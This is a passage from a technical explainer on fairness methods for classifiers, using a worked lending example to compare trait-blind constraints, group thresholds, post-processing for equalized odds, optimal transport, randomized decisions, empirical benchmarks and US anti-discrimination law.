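SAFER cannot distinguish a subgroup that has no real disadvantage from one that is too small for a disadvantage to be detected. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real gap in a small subgroup can go uncorrected. A lender that uses the method should therefore collect more data on small subgroups before it treats a penalty of zero as evidence that they face no disadvantage.

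Much of the technical work no longer needs a specialist. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to prepare the data, suggest a fairness criterion and tune a fair classifier to a chosen limit. With a target gap of 5 points on two standard datasets, every result was within a point of the target. Users can override the software's suggestions, and they have good reason to check them closely because the choice of criterion is a moral one.

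### Training with the trait but deciding without it

Most of these methods can produce a classifier that uses the trait in training but not when making predictions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that using such a classifier to reach statistical parity satisfies anti-classification only formally. The classifier still has to favor one group, so it must use other features to predict who is likely to belong to it.

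Suppose the lender knows only applicants' income bands, which correspond to scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the chances of a loan in the three bands. Parity requires

0.5*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c* = 0.2*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.5*c*,

which is true only if *a* = *c*. The lender must give its best and worst applicants the same chance, and it can make at most 1,060 correct decisions. With a separate threshold for each group, it could reach parity with 1,420.

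Suppose the lender also knows each applicant's district and bank, which together reveal the group 90% of the time but have no relation to repayment within a group. It can refuse people in the middle band whose district and bank suggest group A. This excludes 270 members of group A and 30 members of group B, the group the policy is intended to help, and the selection rates become 53% and 47%. The lender again makes 1,420 correct decisions, while with income alone it could make no more than 1,144 at the same gap in selection rates. It therefore has an incentive to use features that only help it guess people's group, as Lipton and colleagues warned.

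Lipton and colleagues produced the same effect with Zafar and colleagues' method. In their simulated hiring records, employers had judged people only by experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five, and women had longer hair. The constrained classifier nearly equalized hiring rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom they would have turned down.

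A real employer is unlikely to use hair length, so the researchers also tested the method on about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so they introduced bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, five of the 43 applicants whom the constraint moved from admission to rejection were women whose records resembled those of men.

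*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) proves that, whatever the training method, the most accurate classifier with equal selection rates and no access to the protected trait relies on the probability that a person belongs to each group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that training for equal selection rates ignores why the groups differ, and so may amplify the injustice its designers want to correct.

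Lipton and colleagues conclude that a lender seeking parity does better to use the trait openly and set a threshold for each group. They proved that no trait-blind classifier with the same selection rates can be more accurate. Group thresholds also preserve the ranking within each group, and the lender can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a loan. In the admissions data, thresholds brought women's admission rate to nearly 100% of men's, while the constrained classifier never got it above 77.6%. Accuracy was less than one point lower than the constrained classifier's.

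Their proof assumes that the lender knows everyone's true chance of repayment, which no lender does. They also argue, without this assumption, that constraints in training distort the scores, so nobody can say what a score of 0.6 from such a classifier means. A lender that leaves the scores alone and changes the thresholds still has estimates of repayment, and the public can debate a threshold more easily than the value of *η*.

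## Adjusting the decisions of a finished classifier

Post-processing keeps the scores and changes only how the lender turns them into decisions. The lender does not need the training data or the program's code, so it can correct a score bought from a vendor. Its policy is visible in the thresholds, and it can change that policy without starting again. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, point out that the usual alternatives require new data processing or a new classifier whenever a different trait becomes a concern.

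### Equalized odds from two curves

Hardt and colleagues start by drawing a curve for each group, called the ROC curve, which shows the error rates that the lender can achieve with different thresholds. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate and the vertical axis is the true positive rate. In the lending example, the curves pass through these points:

| Scores the lender approves | Group A: false positive rate, true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate, true positive rate |
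|---|---|---|
| none | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 0.8 | 26.3%, 64.5% | 7.1%, 36.4% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 57.9%, 93.5% | 28.6%, 77.3% |
| all | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The lender can reach any point on the straight line between two rows by randomizing. For example, if it gives each person in group A's middle band a 50% chance of a loan, group A's rates fall halfway between the second and third rows. The lender can also reach points under the curve by making worse decisions than its scores allow. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie on or under both curves.

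The two curves cross at a false positive rate of 46.3% and a true positive rate of 82.9%. Group A's curve is lower to the left of this point, and group B's is lower to the right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the crossing is the best common point. Lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point would prevent 9.4 defaults but lose 9.7 repaid loans. Raising it by one percentage point would add 9.4 defaults and only 3.4 repaid loans. A computer can find the best common point by linear programming when the curves consist of a few straight lines, and by numerical search when the score takes many values.

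| Score | Group A: chance of a loan | Group A: approved | Group B: chance of a loan | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 500 | 100% | 200 |
| 0.6 | 63% | 190 | 100% | 300 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0 | 25% | 124 |
| All | 69% | 690 | 62% | 624 |

The number of correct decisions falls from 1,480 to about 1,383. Group A receives 110 fewer loans, 66 of which would have been repaid. Group B receives 124 more, but only about 25 of these will be repaid. The lender now refuses 181 reliable applicants, up from 140. Hardt and colleagues found a similar effect in their American credit data, where equalized odds made it slightly harder for reliable borrowers of every race to get a loan. The gap in positive predictive value also grows, from 4.5 points to 16.

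The method works even if a vendor supplies only a yes or no for each applicant, but the lender would then make fewer correct decisions, about 1,346. It would have to reject a random 9% of the people in group A whom the vendor approved, and approve a third of those in group B whom the vendor refused. Because the lender can't tell a score of 0.8 from one of 0.6, the random rejections would include some of its best applicants.

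Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best possible one, a classifier trained for equalized odds from the start cannot do better than post-processing. Given any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, however many features it uses, the lender could match each applicant with a random person who has the same score and group. The applicant would then get the decision that the classifier would make about that person. The best possible score already contains all the information about repayment in the features, so this swap leaves every error rate unchanged. The resulting rule uses only the score and the group, so post-processing could have produced it. With an imperfect score, the guarantee weakens, and the extra loss depends on how far the score's error rates are from those of the best score.

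### A threshold for each group

Statistical parity and equal opportunity usually need less randomization. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved that the most accurate classifier under either criterion applies one threshold to each group, and they worked out what the thresholds are. For parity between two groups that make up shares *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* of all applicants, where group A has the higher selection rate, they are

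*T<sub>A</sub>* = 1/2 + *t* / (2*p<sub>A</sub>*) and *T<sub>B</sub>* = 1/2 − *t* / (2*p<sub>B</sub>*).

The number *t* is a penalty on the gap in selection rates. Approving someone with score *s* instead of refusing them adds 2*s* − 1 correct decisions on average. If the person is in group A, it also widens the gap in proportion to 1/*p<sub>A</sub>*, so the approval is worthwhile only if 2*s* − 1 exceeds *t*/*p<sub>A</sub>*. In group B an approval narrows the gap, so it can be worthwhile even if 2*s* − 1 is negative. The lender raises *t* until the gap is as small as it wants. Each further point of reduction lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before, because the lender first changes the decisions that lose the least accuracy for each point of reduction.

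Changing the decision for one person affects a small group's selection rate more than a large group's, so the small group's threshold moves further. If group B made up a tenth of all applicants, its threshold would move nine times as far as group A's.

In the lending example, the groups are equal in size and *t* = 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, which puts group A's middle band exactly at its threshold. If the lender refuses everyone in that band, both groups have a selection rate of 50%. If it tolerates a gap of ten percentage points between the selection rates, it should approve a third of the band at random. Agarwal and colleagues' game approaches this rule over many rounds. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proved that, for a broad set of criteria, the best rule needs to randomize only at the thresholds. With finely graded scores, very few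 people are at a threshold.

### Reject-option classification

Kamiran and colleagues arrive at similar thresholds from a theory of how prejudice works. In their model, a decision-maker first judges an applicant on merit and then, perhaps unconsciously, raises that assessment slightly for members of a favored group or lowers it slightly for members of a disadvantaged one. This changes the outcome only for people near the decision boundary. Their method therefore approves everyone from the disadvantaged group with a score between 0.5 − *η* and 0.5 + *η*, and refuses everyone from the favored group in the same range.

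This is the same as setting thresholds of about 0.5 − *η* and 0.5 + *η*. When the groups are equal in size, the formula of Zeng and colleagues gives the same thresholds, so reject-option classification is also the most accurate way to reduce the gap in selection rates. This is generally not true when the sizes differ. The outcome depends heavily on *η*. In the lending example, *η* = 0.1 again produces parity at 50%, while *η* = 0.3 approves everyone in group B and nobody in group A.

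The theory behind the method also doesn't fit this lender. The scores are calibrated, so the people it refuses in group A's middle band had not benefited from any favoritism. Kamiran and colleagues were aware of the danger, which they call reverse discrimination, and they separate "explainable" from "illegal" differences. The explainable part of the gap in selection rates is

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [P(*E<sub>i</sub>* | favored) − P(*E<sub>i</sub>* | disadvantaged)] × P\*(approved | *E<sub>i</sub>*),

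where *E<sub>i</sub>* is a category that experts accept as a legitimate reason, such as an income band, and P\* is the average of the two groups' approval rates in that category. If the lender's three scores correspond to three income bands and income is a legitimate reason, the explainable part is (0.5 − 0.2) × 1 + (0.3 − 0.3) × 1 + (0.2 − 0.5) × 0 = 0.3. This is the entire gap, so by this measure there is nothing to correct.

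This method decides uncertain cases, although the name "reject option" comes from classifiers that decline to decide them. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes a classifier that does leave some cases undecided, with post-processing that controls both fairness and the share of undecided cases. A lender could pass those cases to a loan officer, though the officer might also be prejudiced.

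### Moving scores to a common distribution

Sometimes the score itself is what matters, as when an employer uses a prediction to set a salary. Parity then requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, showed how to achieve this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the best prediction:

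fair score = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *p<sub>h</sub>* × *Q<sub>h</sub>*(*F<sub>g</sub>*(*s*)).

Here *F<sub>g</sub>*(*s*) is the person's rank within their own group *g*, *Q<sub>h</sub>* gives the score at that rank in group *h*, and *p<sub>h</sub>* is group *h*'s share of the population. The method resembles Feldman and colleagues' repair of features, but it applies to the finished score and weights the groups by size. The mathematics comes from optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement.

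Suppose a quarter of a company's workers belong to a minority, and that at some rank the market pays minority workers $40,000 and majority workers $60,000. The formula sets pay for both groups at 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.75 × 60,000 = $55,000. For each minority worker who gains $15,000, three majority workers lose $5,000 each. The total wage bill stays the same, so an employer who doesn't want to cut anyone's pay needs a different rule.

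The transport changes the lender's scores by a mean square of 0.015, compared with 0.065 if everyone were given the overall average of 0.53. The procedure needs repayment records only to build the original score. The adjustment itself requires just a sample of applicants from each group. Chzhen and colleagues proved that if the smaller sample has *N* people, the expected gap in selection rates at any threshold is at most 6/√(*N* + 1), however bad the original score is. With 10,000 people, this limit is about six percentage points.

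A lender can also move the scores only part of the way, which *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) recommends as a compromise between fairness and keeping the original predictions. Moving them halfway leaves a quarter of the original disparity, measured in squared distance. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the approach to causal criteria.

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) applies optimal transport to decisions, including those with more than two outcomes or many groups. Approving an applicant with a score of *s* adds 1 − *s* expected mistakes, and refusing one adds *s*. The lowest error rate under parity comes from turning both groups' scores into the same mix of decisions with the fewest expected mistakes. For the lender, this is 580 mistakes among 2,000 applicants, at a selection rate of 50%. The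 method still produces parity when a vendor's score is inaccurate, but the decisions are less accurate.

### Decisions by lot

The equalized-odds rule gives 190 people in group A's middle band a loan and refuses 110 others with the same score. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects several objections to such lotteries. The lotteries waste information the decision-maker already has. The people who lose do so by chance, and need not be the ones the classifier was least certain about. And if the lender equalizes error rates only by adding random mistakes in the better-served group, it levels down.

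These objections are strongest against the lender that has only a vendor's yes or no, because it withdraws loans from its best applicants at random. They are weaker against the score-based rule, which draws lots only within one band of each group and gives group B more loans. In this example, a finer score could remove the lottery, because the best point is where the curves cross and a fixed threshold for each group could reach it. But if one group's curve were below the other's everywhere, the lender would have to make worse decisions about the better-predicted group than its scores allow.

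*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends lotteries with an argument from the philosopher John Broome. When several people have a claim to something that not all of them can have, giving each a chance respects the claims of those who lose. This is a good argument when the number of hospital beds or university places is fixed. It is weaker for the lender, who has enough money for all 300 people in the middle band and refuses some of them only to make the groups' error rates match.

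The lender could draw one random number for everybody and approve each person whose chance of a loan exceeds it, so that identical applicants get the same answer. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) shows that this almost perfectly preserves individual fairness on average over the possible draws. But the lender would approve either all of group A's middle band or none of it, and no draw would satisfy equalized odds. The paper also gives a more elaborate procedure that keeps the overall rates close to their targets with only a modest loss of individual fairness.

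Noriega-Campero and colleagues would rather collect more information about the people or groups that are hard to classify, as a doctor orders further tests when a diagnosis is uncertain. They tested this on American income data and on a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, where the classifier had to predict poverty. For the same total amount of information, both groups had much lower error rates than under randomization. However, their tests counted every question equally and ignored the time and privacy that people give up by answering. Hardt and colleagues likewise advise using their own method only when better features and more data are unavailable.

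### Different answers for the same score

Even without a lottery, group thresholds treat people with the same score differently. Under the equalized-odds rule, an applicant with a score of 0.6 is certain to get a loan in group B but has only a 63% chance in group A. The anti-classification principle forbids this difference in treatment, and an applicant in group A who is refused can fairly say that she is no riskier than applicants in group B who got loans with the same score.

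Hardt and colleagues reply that the score is in a sense more biased than the outcome it predicts. In the lending example, people who would repay have an average score of 0.70 in group A but 0.58 in group B, and a lower threshold for group B compensates for this difference. This is a good argument for helping group B's reliable applicants, but lowering the threshold doesn't help only them. Four in five of the additional people approved will default, and reliable people in group A are also made worse off.

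Defenders can also cite Lipton and colleagues' case for open group thresholds over constraints that work through proxies. That argument can help a lender choose how to reach equal rates, but it does not support the goal itself or settle whether group thresholds are lawful.

### When the lender doesn't know the group

All these methods need to know each applicant's group when the lender decides, and many lenders don't. One solution is to estimate it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) corrects each person's threshold according to the probability that they belong to each group. With two groups of equal size, the threshold for parity becomes

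1/2 + *t* × [P(A | *x*) − P(B | *x*)].

An applicant whose district and bank suggest group A with a probability of 90% faces a threshold of 1/2 + 0.8*t*, and one for whom they suggest group B with the same probability faces 1/2 − 0.8*t*. With *t* = 0.13, this gives the same decisions as the earlier trait-blind rule that used district and bank to reduce the gap, including its refusals of 30 people in group B. Estimating the trait avoids the need to ask applicants about it, but only by using district and bank as proxies.

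## What tests show about the methods and their cost in accuracy

Experiments have undermined researchers' long-held assumption that changing the data or the training must give better results than group thresholds, which are among the simplest corrections, at least for data in tables. It is harder to test whether any correction makes a classifier less accurate, as many assume, because the answer depends on whether the records used to measure accuracy are right.

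### Why a constraint has a cost, and when it may not

A fairness constraint rules out some classifiers, so the best one left cannot be more accurate than the best one overall if both are judged by the same labels. The two are equally accurate only if the most accurate classifier, or one of several tied for most accurate, meets the constraint. In the lending example, the number of correct decisions falls from 1,480 to 1,420 under parity and to about 1,383 under equalized odds, and no method that uses the same scores could avoid the loss.

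The argument applies only to the labels in the records. Suppose that 180 people recorded as defaulters in group B's lowest band actually repaid, perhaps because the lender counted late payments as defaults only in that group. Group B's true base rate is then 62%, the same as group A's, and 56% of its lowest band would repay.

| Policy | Correct according to the records | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|
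| Original rule | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| Parity at 80% | 1,300 | 1,336 |
| Parity at 50% | 1,420 | 1,240 |

Parity at 80% now improves the lender's decisions, although it looks like the worst policy when judged by the records. A program that searches for the most accurate way to reach parity will choose 50%, because it measures accuracy only against the records, and its decisions will be worse than before. A constraint can therefore raise true accuracy when labels are biased, but only if it changes decisions that were wrong.

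### Faults in the standard datasets

Much of the early evidence came from a few small datasets. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes Adult (which records American incomes), COMPAS and South German Credit as the field's unofficial benchmark, and adds that all three have problems.

By 2021, when Ding, Hardt and colleagues published *Retiring Adult*, more than 300 papers on fairness had used the Adult dataset. The task is to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, using survey data from 1994, when the median income was $26,000. Only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned that much, so a program that predicts a low income for every woman is right for 89% of women. A standard model correctly classified about 85% of people overall and 92.7% of women, though classifiers are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

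Ding and colleagues reconstructed the dataset with people's actual incomes and moved the cutoff. Reaching parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Papers that used the usual $50,000 cutoff may therefore have understated how much accuracy would be lost to fairness in a more typical task.

The German data cover only 1,000 people from 1973–1975, and their coding makes it impossible to recover each person's sex reliably. COMPAS has measurement errors, and some of its features leak information about the outcome. Ding and colleagues offered larger replacements drawn from the American Community Survey, a compulsory census survey. These include five prediction tasks, each covering 0.6 to 3.2 million people.

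### Which point of correction works best

Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat group thresholds on their new datasets. Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) tested this for equalized odds and argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing in two ways.

One problem with comparisons of the methods was that researchers usually made post-processing equalize error rates exactly, while other methods only narrowed the gaps. In the lending example, post-processing makes about 1,383 correct decisions with exactly equal error rates, and about 1,430 if each gap may be as large as five percentage points. Another method that made 1,420 correct decisions with five-point gaps would look more accurate than post-processing if compared with the 1,383 figure, but it would be less accurate than post-processing with the same gaps.

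The other was that a rival might start from a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt dealt with this by "unprocessing", which removes the fairness correction from a model's decisions but keeps its scores. For each dataset, they followed these steps:

1. Train 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning program and fairness method with 50 settings each.
2. Unprocess every model by choosing the group thresholds that make it most accurate, regardless of fairness.
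3. Select the model that is then most accurate on data held back from training.
4. Choose new thresholds for that one model at each permitted gap in error rates, and compare the results with all 1,000 original models on fresh data.

The tests covered 11 settings, with 11,000 models and six datasets. In every setting, the thresholds matched or beat the other methods at every size of gap, within statistical error. The other methods included Zemel and colleagues' prototypes and Agarwal and colleagues' game.

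Fairness methods can still be useful in training. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with one. Cruz and Hardt infer that the method had produced better scores. The extra computing may have helped, since Agarwal and colleagues' game took about ten times as long to train as the plain model. Other research suggests that constraints can help a program learn from noisy labels. A lender could therefore try these methods to get good scores, then set thresholds on the best ones.

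Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds and only tabular data. The thresholds also require the lender to know and use each applicant's group. Theory supports the result within those limits. Hardt and colleagues had proved that post-processing is optimal when the scores are the best possible, and programs that combine many small decision trees probably produce nearly the best possible scores on tabular data. With images or text, good scores may be harder to get, so methods that enforce fairness during training could still have an advantage.

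The survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still states that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because it optimizes for both at once. That reasoning fails when the scores are already close to the best possible, because joint training can then gain almost nothing.

The evidence on pre-processing is less favorable. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, prototypes narrowed the gaps only with a large loss of accuracy, and a method that removes correlations between the features and the trait also did poorly. Even *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), which proposes a new pre-processing method, acknowledges that balancing fairness and performance is often difficult with such methods. One possible reason, according to Sohn and colleagues, is that making a whole record independent of the trait can remove more information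 than fair predictions require.

Oldfield and colleagues compared four pre-processing methods in 2025, but most of their published figures describe the edited data, not a classifier trained on it. Reweighing is designed to remove the gap in labels, and it did so in every dataset. Feldman and colleagues' repair left the gap unchanged because it edits only the features. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the repair is insufficient on its own, but measuring the labels cannot show how the repair affects decisions. In the lending example, reweighing equalized the labels but changed no decisions.

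Oldfield and colleagues' figures are more informative about methods that do change labels. Prototypes reduced the share of positive labels in Adult from 24% to 10%, and in COMPAS from 53% to 3%. "Optimized pre-processing", which makes random changes to features and labels within set limits, narrowed the gap between groups in Adult from 19.5 points to 5 and kept the overall share of positive labels nearly the same. They also reported that a classifier trained on the reweighed Adult data treated the groups more equally at most thresholds and was about as accurate as before, but this was one simple model on a dataset with known faults.

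Engineers nevertheless prefer to correct the data. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found pre-processing in 37.9% of the projects it studied on the code-sharing site GitHub, and post-processing in 17.2%. This is probably largely because resampling a file is easy and works with any learning program.

### How much accuracy fairness costs

Ding and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by requiring parity between Black and White people when a model predicts who earned more than $50,000 across the United States in 2018. "Selection" here means that the model predicts an income above that threshold.

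| Correction | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| Prototypes | 78.7% | 16.6 points |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points |

The thresholds removed nearly the whole gap and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while the prototypes lowered accuracy more and removed very little of the gap. When Ding and colleagues trained and corrected a separate model for each state, reaching parity with thresholds lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

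In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that the methods barely reduced accuracy in four programs that could help only a limited number of people or properties. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose had to decide which apartment buildings to inspect first, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out. The fourth program was hypothetical and would support teachers' fundraising appeals that might otherwise fail.

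All the original models identified a larger share of the people in need in one group than in another. In Johnson County, this share was at least 40% higher for White people than for Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues set separate thresholds for each group that equalized these true positive rates without changing the number of people selected. Positive predictive value never changed by more than one percentage point.

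Scarcity may explain this. If the lender in the example can make only 400 loans, it will choose among the 700 applicants with a score of 0.8, and about 320 loans will be repaid whomever it picks. It can therefore give 234 loans to group A and 166 to group B, which equalizes their true positive rates at 30%, without losing accuracy. With 1,300 loans, equalizing the rates would mean replacing borrowers who score 0.6 with others who score 0.2, and the share of loans repaid would fall from 70.8% to 67.2%. Rodolfa and colleagues likewise expect a larger loss of accuracy where resources are less scarce, or where one group's outcomes are much harder to predict. Their result is encouraging for programs with short lists, but it is not a reliable guide for a lender that approves most applicants.

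### The dispute over criminal justice

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai challenged the view that making risk scores fairer increases crime. They trained models on COMPAS data, corrected them with the grid of penalties that Agarwal and colleagues had proposed, and compared the predictions with later rearrests. The article uses "false positive" in two opposite senses, so counting what happened to the 1,244 defendants is clearer.

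| | Before parity | After parity | Before equalized odds | After equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk, later rearrested | 210 | 20 | 290 | 180 |
| Flagged as high risk, not rearrested | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Correct predictions | 923 | 820 | 952 | 944 |

The corrected model reached parity by flagging almost nobody as high risk. It made 103 fewer correct predictions than the uncorrected model, and it did only slightly better than labeling everyone low risk, which would have been right 803 times.

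Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that courts want to predict whether someone will commit another crime, and that rearrest is a biased measure of this. They cite estimates that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but only 12.5% of illegal drug users. If police arrest Black people more readily, a model can get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime.

This is a sound reason not to treat every lost prediction as harmful, but it cannot show that losing them did no harm. As they acknowledge, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. Their argument also doesn't explain the results for defendants who were not Black. Of the 179 who were later rearrested, the original model flagged 55 and the parity model flagged eight. Police bias against Black people is no reason to dismiss those 47 additional missed rearrests.

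The equalized-odds model supports their title better, since it made only eight fewer correct predictions. That difference is the net result of wrongly flagging 102 fewer people and missing 110 more who were rearrested. Whether this is a small loss depends on how one weighs unnecessary detention against a further crime, but accuracy counts both mistakes equally. The correction also did not equalize the error rates measured by rearrest. Among defendants who were rearrested, the model still flagged 49% of those who were Black and 28% of the others.

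Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also describe an earlier study of American mortgage applications from 2019. In that study, Agarwal and colleagues' game narrowed the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 points to 1.5. Overall accuracy fell by about three points, accuracy for Black applicants fell by almost 15, and the false positive rate rose by 362%. The labels were lenders' past decisions, so a false positive was an applicant whom the model approved but a lender had refused, and nobody knows whether that person would have repaid. The figures therefore measure disagreement with past lenders, which the correction was partly meant to produce.

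### Sensitivity to tuning, measures and data splits

A method's measured performance depends heavily on its setup. Dai and colleagues had five language models configure and tune the same adversarial method to predict which law students would pass the bar exam, with a target gap of five points in selection rates. Four of the resulting classifiers were about 90% accurate. The fifth had nearly the same gap but was only 72.5% accurate. With a method that trains the classifier under constraints instead, all five were about 90% accurate. The tables give no accuracy for an uncorrected classifier, so they don't show how much either method reduces accuracy.

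Results also depend on how researchers prepare and divide the data. In 2019 Friedler and colleagues reported in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* that results could change with the random split between training and test data. A small advantage on a single split is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. Oldfield and colleagues still consider inconsistent preparation a threat to the reliability of the field's results.

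Rankings can also change with the measure. The subtitle of *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) states that the effectiveness of its reweighting method depends on the fairness objective. The number of groups matters too. In Cruz and Hardt's income data, the most accurate model had a gap in error rates of up to 38 points among four racial groups, but 16 points between the two largest. Correcting for one protected trait can also increase bias on others, as happened in research cited by *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) and in Kamiran and Calders' example of ten job applicants.

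The advantage of thresholds for equalizing error rates is robust, because Cruz and Hardt found it across many datasets and model settings and theory predicts it. The accuracy lost by imposing fairness varies more, from nothing to many points, depending on the task, the criterion and the number of people selected.

### Moving to another population

A correction that works where engineers developed it may fail elsewhere. Suppose the lender has reached parity by refusing group A's middle band, so it approves 50% of each group. It then opens a branch in a region where group A is the same, but group B has 400 people with a score of 0.8, 300 with 0.6 and 300 with 0.2. The scores are still calibrated there, but the old thresholds approve 50% of group A and 70% of group B.

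Ding and colleagues trained income models in one American state and tested them in the others. Accuracy and the gap in selection rates could each rise or fall, and a model corrected to satisfy parity in its original state often violated it elsewhere. Correcting each state separately gave better results than one national correction, with 80.2% accuracy rather than 79.2% and parity nearly satisfied. But this approach requires deciding where to draw the boundaries, and that choice affects who gets selected.

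Changes over time did less damage. A national model from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, while its gap in selection rates stayed about the same, with or without a correction. Rodolfa and colleagues also tested their thresholds on later cohorts. In Johnson County, the true positive rates for Black and White people stayed close to equal, but the rates for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, varied much more. A lender should therefore check small groups more often, and should not assume that results from four fairly calm years will hold in a recession.

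### Language models and pretrained tabular models

Some newer classifiers learn mainly from data other than the lender's own records. A language model can judge a written description of an applicant, and a pretrained tabular model is trained on many other tables before it is given the lender's. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares language models with eight conventional correction methods, which cover all three points of correction and combinations of them, and concludes that language models are not a complete solution.

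Cruz and Hardt tested neither kind of model. A lender can still apply their method to any model that produces a score for each person, though the results will be only as good as the scores. In-processing is less practical here because a lender that uses a pretrained model unchanged has no training to modify. If a language model answers only yes or no, the lender will lose more accuracy by meeting equalized odds, just as it does when a vendor withholds its scores.

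## What United States law requires and forbids

Group thresholds may be the most accurate correction, but whether they are legal depends on the kind of decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers jobs, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans, the Fair Housing Act covers housing and mortgages, and Title VI of the 1964 act covers programs that receive federal money. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause restricts governments. All of these prohibit disparate treatment, but federal agencies, courts and states disagree about which of the statutes also prohibit disparate impact.

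### The two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment doesn't require hostility. A lender that refused everyone in group B because of the group's base rate would commit it even if the prediction was accurate. A lender that chose a neutral feature to exclude group B would also commit it.

Disparate impact liability goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded more Black workers, and neither had much to do with performance on the job. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win by requiring the plaintiff to disprove the employer's business justification, and in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 Congress moved that burden to the employer. The resulting test has three steps,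 which the Justice Department's legal advisers set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

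If a similar test applied to the lender in the example, a plaintiff would begin with the selection rates of 80% and 50%. The lender would answer that 68% of the people it approves in group B repay, compared with 20% of those it refuses. The plaintiff would then need to propose another way of choosing borrowers that works as well and affects the groups less unequally.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) expected many claims against learned classifiers to fail at the second step, because a training program keeps the features that help to predict the outcome. This defense is weaker if the outcome is a poor choice of target. The program at St George's predicted the selection panel's decisions very well, but that was no evidence that it chose good doctors.

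### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is a rough test for the first step. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In the lending example, group B's selection rate divided by group A's is 50/80 = 0.625, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

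The lender could reach 0.8 by approving 64% of group B, which means 140 more approvals. If it picked these people at random from those with a score of 0.2, about 28 would repay and 112 would default. It could instead refuse 175 people in group A's middle band, 105 of whom would have repaid.

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates and doesn't account for error rates. A lender that applied the same four-fifths threshold to true positive rates would pass, since the ratio between the two groups is 77.3/93.5 = 0.83. The rule doesn't define disparate impact, and it isn't in the credit statute.

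### Whether race-aware correction is discrimination

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Before the act, public employment agencies had been reporting aptitude scores as percentiles within each applicant's racial group, a practice called race norming. Feldman and colleagues' repair is nearly the same operation, since it replaces each person's score with one based on their rank within their group. Setting a separate threshold for each group amounts to using different cutoffs. An employer would struggle to defend either method if a court regarded its classifier as a test.

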